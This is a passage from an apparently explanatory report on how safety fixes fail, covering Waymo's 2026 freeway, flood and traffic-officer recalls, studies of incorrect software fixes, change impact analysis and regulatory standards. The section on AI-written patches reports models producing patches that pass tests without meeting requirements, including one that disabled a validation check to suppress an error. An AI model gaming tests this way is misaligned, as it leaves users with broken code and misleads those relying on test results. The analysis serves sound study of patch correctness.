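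Waymo added freeway driving to its service in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, then in Miami in May 2026 and Austin that September, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### Thirteen entries in April and May

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events. In six of them, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to improve "awareness and response to freeway closures". The report does not say how long that took. On 18 May, seven cars on Bay Area freeways drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and its safety board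 decided on a recall on 8 June.

In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade described a ride from San Mateo to San Francisco that May. He said the lanes were merging, there were construction signs and lights, and police were in the distance, "and it sped up". Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

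The April changes did not prevent the May events, possibly because the two groups of closures differed. If a road authority announces a closure, Waymo can mark the ramp as closed in its maps and route its cars elsewhere. But if a crew puts out cones without notice or moves them during the night, the car has to detect the closure itself. The recall report does not say whether the Bay Area closures were planned.

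### Two causes

Waymo gave two causes for the defect. The software could fail to recognise a construction zone, or it could wrongly give priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the first case, the car treats a closed lane as open. In the second, it enters the closed lane to avoid another hazard, even though it may have detected the closure. Waymo did not name the other hazards, but they could include a vehicle that merges suddenly or is stopped ahead.

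A simple model shows why each cause needs its own correction. Let m be the probability that the software misses a closure, and suppose that the car then always drives in. Let q be the probability that it drives in to avoid another hazard after recognising the closure. Then:

P(entry) = m + (1 − m) × q

With invented values of 10% for m and 20% for q, the car enters 28% of the time. Perfect recognition would reduce this to 20%, because the car would still enter some closures it recognised. A perfect priority rule would reduce it to 10%, because the rule cannot act on a closure the software missed. Waymo attributes the Phoenix events to missed signs, but it joins the two causes with "and/or" for the seven Bay Area events, so its report does not show how many each cause explains.

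The priority rule is also harder to write than the one for school buses, where a car that has already stopped can stay where it is. A car at freeway speed that brakes hard for a row of cones may be hit from behind, and moving into an empty closed lane may sometimes be the safest way to avoid a crash. Engineers therefore can't rank construction zones above every other hazard. Waymo wrote that its new software would prioritise them "more appropriately", but didn't say which hazards would still take priority over them.

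### The June remedy

Waymo's first version of the report, submitted on 17 June, promised only software improvements and "additional operational protocols". The amended version of 2 July listed the changes:

| Change | When it helps |
|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | Before entry |
| More appropriate priority for construction zones over other hazards | Before entry |
| Operational changes to identify planned construction zones | Before entry |
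| Lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone | After entry |
| Better response to emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone | After entry |
| More ways for remote assistants to help | After entry |

This correction was broader than the school bus hotfix as Waymo described it, because it also covered what a car should do once it was in the wrong place. Slowing down helps however the car got there. At 30 mph a car has a quarter of the kinetic energy it has at 60 mph, and workers have more time to get clear. But the car slows only if the software detects that it may be in a construction zone, so this protection doesn't work when the software misses a closure completely.

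According to the amended report, Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, began to resume freeway operations on 25 June and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the return to freeways in July, as does Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), which says it started in Phoenix on the 29th. The company's report is the better source, though the dates may not conflict, since "freeway operations" might include trips without paying passengers.

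### Closed lanes again in November

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. These dates come from a California Department of Motor Vehicles spokesman quoted in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

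The police on I-280 were running a traffic break to clear debris. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody can pass and the road ahead empties (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get around the police. According to Freedom Bunker, the Highway Patrol said that several officers had to block the car with their cruisers before it stayed back.

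On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo said it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. Waymo's recall of 19 November (26E086) covers eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers. The last three happened after both incidents the DMV cited, while the cars were still allowed on freeways.

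The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* counts the November pause as Waymo's second on freeways since the 2025 launch. Waymo's report also mentions restrictions after the Phoenix events in April, so November was at least the third time the company limited freeway driving in response to closures.

### Same defect or a different one

The two recalls describe almost the same danger, but the November description is wider:

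| | June recall (26E035) | November recall (26E086) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Car may enter a freeway construction zone and drive at speed | Car may enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving |
| Stated cause | Missed construction zone, wrong priority, or both | "Unusual circumstances", in press accounts |
| Events | 13, from 11 April to 18 May | 11, from 1 October to 9 November |
| Vehicles | 3,871, with the fifth-generation ADS | 4,488, with the fifth- or sixth-generation ADS |
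| Remedy | New software and operational changes | No freeway driving while Waymo develops a remedy |

The November wording comes from a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It still covers construction zones, but also lanes closed for other reasons, such as a crash, debris or a police operation. NHTSA's letter about the June recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), had already referred to a car that enters "a closed freeway construction zone" and keeps driving.

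The hazard is therefore the same, and the June remedy was incomplete at best, since cars drove into construction zones again after Waymo had installed it. The published accounts don't establish whether the defect is also the same. The June changes may have improved recognition or priorities, but not enough. A later software release may have undone some of the improvement, which would make the November failures a regression. Or the cars may have encountered closures that their software mishandled in a new way.

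Another possibility is that the June corrections worked less well on the sixth-generation system than on the one for which Waymo reported them. The June recall covered only cars capable of driverless freeway operation, which excluded the sixth-generation system, but the November recall includes it. This explanation applies only if sixth-generation cars caused some of the autumn events, and neither Waymo nor the DMV has said which generation was involved.

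The June remedy may have had some effect even though the number of events was similar. The November recall covered 16% more cars, and Waymo had added freeway service in Austin and expanded elsewhere in California. As with the school buses, a fair comparison would require knowing how many closures the cars encountered.

The I-280 incident is the clearest example of a case that the June remedy did not describe. Waymo had improved the response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". That condition would have fit a ride like Slade's, with police and construction in the same place. A traffic break like the one on I-280 has no cones or closure signs, and the closure moves along the road with the patrol cars. If the software followed the condition as written, the improvement would not have applied there.

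The DMV noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions after May, CBS News reports. Before lifting its order, the DMV now wants broader evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo can still collect this evidence because it may continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel.

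### Flooded roads

After both freeway failures, Waymo first narrowed the cars' operating scope, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which they are approved to drive. It had done the same after a flood in San Antonio, Texas. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car there came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

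Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 cars, says that on higher-speed roads a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be impassable. The failure was in the car's response to a hazard its sensors had detected. The interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from higher-speed roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding, rather than changing the car's behaviour so that it would stop.

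The two kinds of correction reduce different parts of the risk:

expected failures = encounters with the danger × probability of a wrong response

Restricting when and where the cars drive reduces how often they encounter floods, and better software reduces how often they respond wrongly. If the weather controls prevent 90% of encounters with floods, they prevent about 90% of the failures, even if nobody yet knows why the software responds wrongly. They also protect against related faults, such as a car misjudging the depth of the water. They are quick to apply as well; Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the San Antonio incident, before it had a software fix.

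The other 10% of encounters are as dangerous as before, because the car still behaves the same way when it reaches the water. The restriction covers only roads with higher speed limits and relies on weather forecasts, which can miss a sudden storm and cannot predict a burst water main. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News. The speed limits on those streets may have been too low for the restriction to apply, or the weather controls may have failed to keep the cars away.

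Restricting service also inconveniences passengers, who can't get a ride in heavy rain, when they may most want one. Engadget points out that losing freeway access can make trips longer and change how Waymo's prices compare with Uber's or Lyft's. Avoiding freeways can also create other risks, because the cars drive further on streets with junctions and pedestrians. These drawbacks are probably acceptable for a few weeks while engineers work on a proper correction, but they have to be weighed against the benefit again if the restriction lasts for months.

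NHTSA's letter to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), recorded that every affected car had received the interim flood restriction, but it still required an amended report describing the final remedy. The failure therefore remained officially open, although the immediate danger had fallen.

### An officer hidden from view

Waymo's other recall of 19 November, numbered 26E087, concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision on 8 May 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* and TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* give secondhand accounts of the filing with the same sequence of events. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved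 forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

An instruction to stop remains in force until the officer withdraws it. Losing sight of the officer changes what the car knows, but it does not change the instruction. A rule that holds the car only while it can see the signal therefore releases it too early. A rule with memory works differently:

| What the car sees | Rule without memory | Rule with memory |
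|---|---|---|
| The officer signals it to stop | Stop | Stop |
| Crossing traffic hides the officer | Go if the way looks clear | Stay stopped |
| The officer waves it through | Go | Go |

TecnoAndroid concludes that the car did not retain the officer's gesture. This fits the sequence of events, but the software might instead have stored the instruction and let it expire too soon.

When an officer stops one line of traffic to let another through, the second line passes between the officer and the waiting car. The car's view of the officer is therefore most likely to be blocked while the danger that justified the instruction is still present, which is when remembering the instruction matters most. The officer may also be able to see a vehicle that the car cannot detect. In this case an obstruction hid the other vehicle and made the intersection look clear to the car, so the car's own view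 was a poor reason to overrule the person directing traffic.

In the school bus recall, cars that had stopped also moved off too early, before the bus had switched off its signals. But the stated cause was a priority rule, and remembering the officer's gesture would not have corrected it. Memory also creates a new case, because the car could wait indefinitely if the officer leaves while hidden from view. Engineers therefore have to decide what else can end the instruction. A remote assistant could help, but one who relies on the car's cameras has the same blocked view.

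Waymo began installing the correction in mid-September, about four months after the collision, and finished on 6 November. It could not easily have avoided the problem by restricting where or when its cars drove. A company can plan around a forecast storm or keep its cars off freeways, but police may start directing traffic at any intersection after a crash or a power cut. AutoSpies attributes the late recall filing partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

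### Waymo's position and the injury record

Waymo called the two November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" in a statement quoted by Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. It said the closed-lane events behind the November recall had caused no collisions or injuries. Nobody was hurt in the San Antonio flood incident. The manual traffic case involved a collision, but the press accounts do not say whether anyone was injured.

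Waymo also points to its wider safety record. In June it said its cars had 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers, and by September it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes. Using federal data, the Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

As with the school buses, these overall figures are weak evidence about one rare danger, in this case the danger to someone working in a closed lane. Eleven entries without a collision is also a small sample. If each entry independently had a 24% chance of a collision, 11 in a row without one would still happen about one time in 20. The real risk may be far lower, particularly if the June remedy slowed the cars as intended, but the count cannot establish that, and the DMV had good reason to act before a car hit a worker.

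## How often software fixes are wrong or incomplete

Studies of how often software fixes are wrong or incomplete report rates from a few percent to about a third, partly because they counted different things. These studies mostly sampled ordinary software. The Therac-25, Patriot, Boeing and Waymo corrections cannot be used to estimate the rate, because people studied them after a failure and an estimate needs a sample that also includes successful fixes.

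### Medical-device recalls

The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) contains some of the few figures on safety-critical products. The agency analysed 3,140 medical-device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them (7.7%) to software failures. In 192 of those 242 (79%), a software change made after the product's first release had introduced the defect.

The 79% figure is a share of recalls, not the failure rate of software changes. Assuming each of the 192 recalls came from one change, one in ten changes led to a recall if manufacturers made 1,920 changes in those years, and one in a hundred did if they made 19,200. The FDA does not give the number of changes. It also counted changes of every kind, including new features. Waymo's August 2025 release, which had a new prediction method, would be included in such a count whether or not it corrected anything.

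The figures show that most of the software defects that led to recalls were introduced after the device's first release, so testing it thoroughly before then is not enough.

### Incorrect fixes in operating systems

A 2011 study by Yin, Yuan and colleagues, *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, is a better source for the chance that a given fix is wrong. They sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system developed over 12 years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users.

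Rates like these add up quickly over a series of fixes. If each fix has a 14.8% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five is wrong is:

1 − (1 − 0.148)⁵ ≈ 55%

At 24.4% it is about 75%.

Concurrency bugs, which arise when tasks running at the same time interfere with each other, were the hardest common type to fix, and developers got 39% of those fixes wrong. The race condition behind the Tyler overdoses was a concurrency bug. Control systems often have to run several tasks at once, so this figure may be more relevant to them than the overall rate.

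Yin and colleagues also found that the people who wrote and reviewed incorrect fixes usually did not know the code well enough. In 27% of cases, the developer had never worked on the files involved. This would be evidence that inexperience contributes to the errors only if developers new to the files wrote a smaller share of the correct fixes.

### Measuring coverage and disruption

An incorrect fix can leave part of the old bug in place, create a new one, or both. The coverage and disruption measures that Gu and colleagues proposed separate these outcomes. Imagine an infusion pump that accepts settings from 1 to 100 millilitres per hour and, because of a bug, delivers too little at every setting above 90. A hospital reports the failure at 100. Three engineers each write a patch that increases the flow over a different range:

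| Patch | Settings it changes | Coverage | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 to 100 | 5 of the 10 faulty settings | None |
| B | 86 to 100 | All 10 | 86 to 90 now deliver too much |
| C | 91 to 100 | All 10 | None |

All three patches pass a test at 100. Patch A would fail at 93 and patch B at 88, but an engineer who has seen only the hospital's report has no particular reason to test either value.

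Gu and colleagues built a prototype tool, Fixation, to look for such inputs in Java programs. It starts with the path the program took through its code when it failed and collects other paths that differ by a limited number of steps. For each path, it works backwards from the failure to find which inputs would cause it. It then checks whether those inputs can still cause the failure in the patched program and, if so, outputs an example. To look for disruption, it runs random inputs and the project's regression tests.

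The tool detected the bad fixes from real projects that the researchers tested it on. But it could handle only conditions on whole numbers and true-or-false values. It can also miss a faulty input whose path lies beyond the limit, and someone has to express the failure as a condition the program can check.

To estimate how common bad fixes are, the researchers read the comments on reopened bugs in three open-source projects, Ant, AspectJ and Rhino. Developers reopen a bug when its fix fails a regression test or the symptom returns. Bad fixes accounted for 66% to 80% of the reopened bugs, depending on the project. Developers had reopened only 4% to 7.25% of all bugs, so roughly 3% to 5% of all bugs in each project had bad fixes.

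The study's headline figure of 9% is a share of all 31,201 bugs in the Apache database. It counts 1,977 bad fixes and 830 duplicate reports of them, and without the duplicates it would be 6.3%. The database probably includes some bugs that nobody had tried to fix, so the share of fixes that were bad would be higher. Gu and colleagues say they undercounted bad fixes, because people do not always reopen a bug after a bad fix.

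The fix for one regression bug can cause a second, and the fix for the second can cause a third. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* examined such chains using 1,579 regression bugs from 57 versions of Linux.

### Bugs that took more than one change

Researchers also find incomplete fixes by counting the bugs that developers returned to. In 2012 Park and others searched Mozilla and two parts of the Eclipse programming environment for bugs with more than one commit (a set of code changes recorded together). They found that 22.5% to 32.8% of resolved bugs had needed more than one attempt, according to *Supplementary Bug Fixes vs. Re-opened Bugs* (An, Khomh and Adams, 2014), which repeated the analysis. Typically, developers had forgotten to copy a change to related code, mishandled a condition or left a restructuring of the code unfinished.

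An and colleagues studied five projects, including those three, and found a range of 10.3% to 26.9%. The lowest figure came from WebKit, a web browser component, where many commits did not identify the bug they addressed, so the study did not count them.

But a second commit does not prove that the first was wrong. One Mozilla bug concerned building parts of the software in parallel. Developers made a first change in October 2008, extended it to more of the build system in November 2009, and three days later committed a "bustage fix", a repair for something they had just broken. The method counts both later commits as supplementary fixes, but only the last was clearly a repair. Developers may also split a correction into several small commits, especially when they finish within a day, as they did for most bugs.

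An and colleagues found that only 21.6% to 33.8% of the bugs with several commits had also been reopened. Taking the highest value of each range, at most about 9% of bugs in any of the five projects had several commits and were also reopened. This is much closer to Gu's results than to Park's.

An and colleagues also found that 33% to 57.5% of reopened bugs had only one commit, and concluded that developers had mostly closed these bugs too early rather than fixed them wrongly. This is hard to reconcile with Gu's finding that bad fixes caused at least two-thirds of reopenings. The two studies covered different projects and used different methods. An's program could miss a second fix if the commit message didn't mention the bug, while Gu's team read what developers had written about each reopening. Gu's method therefore gives better evidence of why a bug was reopened, though it relies on the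 researchers' judgement.

### Patches written by AI

AI coding systems now write many patches, and developers often judge these patches by whether they pass a set of tests. A common benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The AI system receives a description of each problem and the code from before the fix, and the benchmark runs tests on the resulting patch.

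*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 patches that the tools CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands had written and that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The benchmark ran only the test files that the human developers had changed for their own fix. When the researchers ran every test in each project, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

The researchers then compared each AI patch with the developers' fix. They had a language model write tests designed to pass with one patch and fail with the other. They ran each test 20 times with each patch and excluded tests that gave inconsistent results. The remaining tests showed that 260 AI patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the developers' fix, and 215 of those had passed all the developers' tests.

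A patch can behave differently and still be correct, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Half of the incorrect patches solved the reported problem but broke something else, and six were partial fixes.

One of the regressions was in SymPy, the mathematics library. With a certain setting switched off, the program rejected ordinary points because it wrongly concluded that they had imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check, but CodeStory's patch skipped it whenever the setting was off. This removed the error message but also made the program accept points that did have imaginary coordinates. The equivalent in a control system would be disconnecting an interlock to stop its false alarms.

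Wang and colleagues estimated that about 11% of the passing patches were incorrect. They applied the 22-in-77 rate to all 260 divergent patches, which gives about 74, and added the 23 that failed a developer's test but did not show up in the comparison. They counted none of the undecided patches as wrong, because the problem description did not make clear what the program should do in those cases. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

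These tools are now old. A later review, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 33 studies and audits. One study used AI-generated tests to decide which patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o to accept. Among the patches that passed, 21.8% of Claude's and 33.0% of GPT-4o's failed tests that the systems had not seen. Newer models have since replaced both.

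The models then revised their patches using the results of the generated tests:

| | Passed generated tests | Also passed unseen tests | Failed unseen tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before revision | 229 | 179 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 251 | 187 | 64 |
| GPT-4o, before revision | 176 | 118 | 58 |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 198 | 127 | 71 |

Revision produced a few more good patches, but even more that only looked good. A model that can see the test results may learn to pass the test without meeting the requirement, and a generated test may be based on the same misunderstanding as the patch.

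Wu and colleagues also describe SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. However, some of the rejected patches may have been correct. Before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS team had to revise or remove new tests for 53 problems because those tests required details specific to the developers' fix. An OpenAI audit of 138 problems in the original benchmark found similar faults, including tests for requirements that the problem description did not mention.

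These percentages do not show whether AI systems write better or worse fixes than people. Yin and colleagues studied fixes that had gone into operating systems and been there long enough for problems to appear, whereas the AI patches had only passed a benchmark's tests and had not necessarily been reviewed for release. Newer AI systems solve more of the benchmark's problems, but a higher pass rate does not show whether a smaller share of the passing patches is wrong.

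### Applying the figures to control systems

No average of these results would be meaningful, because each study divided by something different:

| Study | What it counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|
| FDA | Recalls due to defects introduced by later changes | Software-related device recalls | 79% |
| Yin and colleagues | Incorrect fixes that affected users | Sampled fixes for bugs found after release | At least 14.8% to 24.4% |
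| Gu and colleagues | Bad fixes and duplicate reports of them | All bugs in the Apache database | 9% |
| An and colleagues | Bugs with more than one fixing commit | Resolved bugs | 10.3% to 26.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix | AI patches that passed the benchmark | 29.6% |

Even with a shared definition, people may disagree about a particular patch. In another study that Wu and colleagues review, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers judging each one. All five agreed on only 118.

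The studies also leave out faults that nobody has found. If 20% of fixes are wrong but users or researchers notice only half of those, the measured rate is 10%. Liu and colleagues searched Linux for code similar to code that developers had already corrected, and found two incomplete security fixes that had gone unnoticed. Rare timing faults, such as the Therac-25's overflowing counter, are especially easy to miss.

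Of these measurements, only the FDA's comes from safety-critical products, but it is old and does not show how often fixes are wrong. Most of the recalls it counts predate the June 1997 rule that required manufacturers to validate device software, including changes to existing software. The rates in the other studies can't be assumed to apply to control software. Engineers may test control software more thoroughly than a web browser, which would lower the rate of bad fixes, but it also has to handle physical situations that its tests may not include, which could raise the rate.

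A manufacturer could measure how often its own fixes are wrong or incomplete by recording every fix it releases and tracking each one for a fixed period. It would have to look for repeats of the original failure and for other failures that lead to the same hazard.

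## Finding everything a change affects

Before releasing a fix, engineers can look for the cases it misses through change impact analysis, a systematic search for every requirement, component, hazard and test that a change may affect. The analysis is most useful before the change is made, while engineers can still choose a different one.

Suppose the driverless taxi counts its passengers at pick-up and stores the number in a variable called `occupants`. A woman travelling alone gives birth on the way to hospital. When the taxi arrives, a nurse takes the baby from her through the open door. The software has counted one person in and one person out, so it ends the trip and takes its next booking with the mother still on the back seat. The engineers propose a new line of code that raises `occupants` from one to two when the cabin camera detects a birth.

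They analyse the proposed line in four steps:

1. State the change and the reason for it. The reason here is that the taxi can leave with a passenger inside, so a reviewer can ask whether the new line is enough to prevent that.
2. List everything directly connected to the changed value: the requirements that mention it, the code and data that use it, the hazards involved, the instructions that support staff follow and the existing tests.
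3. Repeat step 2 for each item on the list, following the dependencies outward. A branch ends when the engineers can show that the next item behaves the same with the new value.
4. Decide what to analyse and test again, and write down why the rest can stay as it is.

Engineers waste time on testing if the list is too long, but if it is too short, part of the car goes into service with a value nobody has tested.

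### Traceability links and program slices

A traceability link is a recorded connection between two items, such as a requirement and the code that implements it. One chain of links for the taxi might be:

hazard (the taxi leaves with someone inside who needs care) → requirement (end a trip only when everyone has left) → code that ends the trip → test with two passengers who get out separately

An engineer who changes this code follows the chain up to the requirement, then down to any other code that implements it, such as a separate routine for shared trips. But people have to record the links and keep them up to date, and the links can't cover newborns if nobody has written a requirement about them.

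Program slicing finds dependencies in the code itself. Mark Weiser, a computer scientist, described the technique in 1981. A forward slice contains the statements that a given value can affect, and a backward slice contains the statements that can affect it. In this simplified taxi program, line 3 is the proposed change:

```
1  occupants = people counted at pick-up
2  when labour starts:   tell 911 "passengers: " + occupants
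3  when a baby is born:  occupants = occupants + 1
4  if belts_fastened < occupants:  pull over
5  remaining = occupants - people_who_left
6  if remaining = 0:  trip_over = true
7  if trip_over:  lock the doors and take the next booking
8  fare = distance * rate
```

Lines 4 to 7 run repeatedly during the trip and form the forward slice from line 3. Lines 4 and 5 use `occupants`, line 6 uses the result of line 5, and line 7 depends on line 6. A text search for "occupants" would find lines 1 to 5 but miss lines 6 and 7, where the taxi locks its doors and drives away. The fare in line 8 does not depend on the number of people, so it is not in the slice. Line 2 is not in the slice either, because labour comes before the birth, but a tool that could not work out the order would include it to be safe.

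Backward slices help with diagnosis. The backward slice from line 7 contains lines 1, 3, 5 and 6, where an error could make the taxi leave too early. If Skeel is right about the Patriot, a backward slice from the range-gate calculation would have contained both time conversions, including the old one that the programmers overlooked.

Slicing is harder when parts of a system run on different computers and exchange messages, because no single program contains the whole dependency. It also helps little inside a neural network, where almost every output can depend on every input. A forward slice from Waymo's changed prediction method would probably have included the function that makes way for buses, but also most of the car's other driving decisions.

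### What tracing the code misses

The forward slice shows a regression. After the birth, line 4 compares one fastened belt with two occupants and makes the taxi pull over on the way to hospital, whereas the old software would have kept driving.

The new line in the rule for ending the trip works when the nurse takes the baby, because 2 − 1 leaves one person in the taxi. But if the mother carries the baby out and the camera counts only one person leaving, `remaining` stays at one and the empty taxi waits at the hospital entrance. The old software would have ended that trip correctly.

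Now suppose that two paramedics get in to examine the mother, then step out to fetch a stretcher. The camera counts two people leaving, so `occupants` drops from 2 to 0. The taxi locks its doors and drives off with the mother and baby inside, which is the hazard the engineers wanted to remove. The engineers could follow every use of `occupants` without noticing the fault, because the code has no line that counts people who get in after pick-up.

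A hazard review can find such a fault because it starts with how people could be harmed. In Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, the method Thomas describes, engineers take each control action and ask when it would be dangerous to perform it, omit it, perform it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. Asking when it would be dangerous to lock the doors makes them consider who might be inside or outside the taxi.

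| Function | What tracing the code finds | What only the hazard review finds |
|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt check | One belt for two people makes the taxi pull over | An adult belt does not protect a newborn, so fastening a second belt would satisfy the check without making the baby safe |
| Rule for ending the trip | The trip may never end if the mother carries the baby out | Paramedics who get in and out can end the trip while the mother is still inside |
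| Door locking | A wrong count can lock the doors at the wrong time | Locked doors can keep a returning ambulance crew away from a patient |
| Message to emergency services | A text search finds that the message uses `occupants` | The message went out before the birth, and the dispatcher doesn't know that there are now two patients, one of them a newborn |

An engineer who thought carefully about line 2 might notice the outdated message without a formal review. But they couldn't tell from the code alone what a dispatcher does with the number, such as deciding whether to send a second crew. Once the review finds that people can get in during a trip, the engineers can trace `people_who_left` in the code as well.

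### What the rules require

Five sets of rules cover software changes in the industries discussed here:

| Rule | Applies to | Main requirement for a change | Current text |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3 | Industrial safety systems in general | Authorised request, impact analysis and renewed checks | 2010 edition |
| ISO 26262-8 | Electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles | Change request, impact analysis and a decision by authorised people | 2018 edition |
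| DO-178C | Aircraft software | Impact analysis and the checks it identifies | 2011 edition |
| IEC 62304 | Medical-device software | Analysis of new risks and of effects on existing protections | 2006 edition, amended in 2015 |
| UN Regulation 156 | Vehicles that permit software updates | A record of each update's purpose and effects | In force since 2021 |

Under IEC 61508-3, engineers need an authorised request before they change released software. According to the 61508 Association's guide for assessors (2023), the request should give the reason for the change, its scope and the hazards it may affect. If the impact analysis shows an effect on safety, the engineers return to an appropriate earlier stage of development, such as the requirements stage if a requirement was mistaken. They then check the changed modules and any others the change affects, run regression tests and revalidate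 the complete system.

The guide also treats a change to the compiler's optimisation level as a significant modification. The compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and at a higher optimisation level it may remove a defensive check that appears to do nothing. An engineer would not find this removal by comparing the old and new source code.

Voting on a third edition of IEC 61508-3 closed on 13 November 2026. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the new edition adds requirements on regression testing and collects the traceability requirements in one table. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists early 2027 as the expected publication date.

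ISO 26262-8 sets out a similar process for road vehicles. The change request must describe the exact change and the reason for it, and the impact analysis must identify the components and documents involved and any effect on safety. IEC 62304 requires medical device manufacturers to ask whether a change could introduce new causes of a hazardous situation or interfere with an existing protection. The taxi's engineers would find the seat-belt check by asking the second question.

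For aircraft, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way to comply with the regulations, but not the only way. A company that follows this guidance when modifying approved software must determine how extensive the change is, what it affects and what verification it needs. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* is the European counterpart.

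The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) adds that the analysis should cover unmodified requirements, design and code that the change affects. It also lists tools, hardware, configuration data and the software level, which depends on how severe the software's failures could be and determines how much checking it needs. If a company extends a function without revising the severity, as happened with MCAS, it may choose too low a level and do too little checking.

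UN Regulation 156 gives government authorities a larger role. According to Zastrow (2021), manufacturers must record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect and whether it affects any requirement for type approval (an authority's approval of a vehicle model before sale). Software identification numbers link the installed software to the approvals that depend on it. The UN's vehicle forum adopted changes to the rules on these numbers in November 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*.

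An assessor can check fairly easily that an impact analysis exists, has the right approvals and refers to the original bug report. Telling whether the analysis has missed something is much harder. An analysis of the taxi that listed lines 4 to 7, with a test for each, might look complete to an assessor who had not thought of the paramedics.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Medical-device manufacturers in the United States normally need a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. AI software that they expect to retrain regularly could require repeated reviews. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, which allows a stated set of future changes without a separate review of each. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued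 it in August 2025.

A plan has three parts. The first describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is the protocol for making them, including the data, the tests, the pass criteria and how updates reach users. The third is an impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of each change and how the changes might affect one another.

For example, a company might sell software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining with images from new scanners, as long as the software still detects at least 92% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans and wrongly flags no more than 10% of healthy patients. If a retrained version detects 94% of strokes but wrongly flags 13% of healthy patients, the company can't release it under the plan. The company also couldn't use the plan to add tumour detection, which would need a new review.

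These plans let manufacturers do much of the impact analysis when they are not rushing to correct a failure. But manufacturers have to foresee the change, and patches made after accidents usually correct something they did not foresee. The plans are therefore more useful for routine retraining than for emergency fixes.

### Checking a remedy after release

The United States does not apply UN Regulation 156. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly deals with defects after the vehicles are sold. It opens recall queries, like the one into Waymo's school bus fix, once the remedy is in use.

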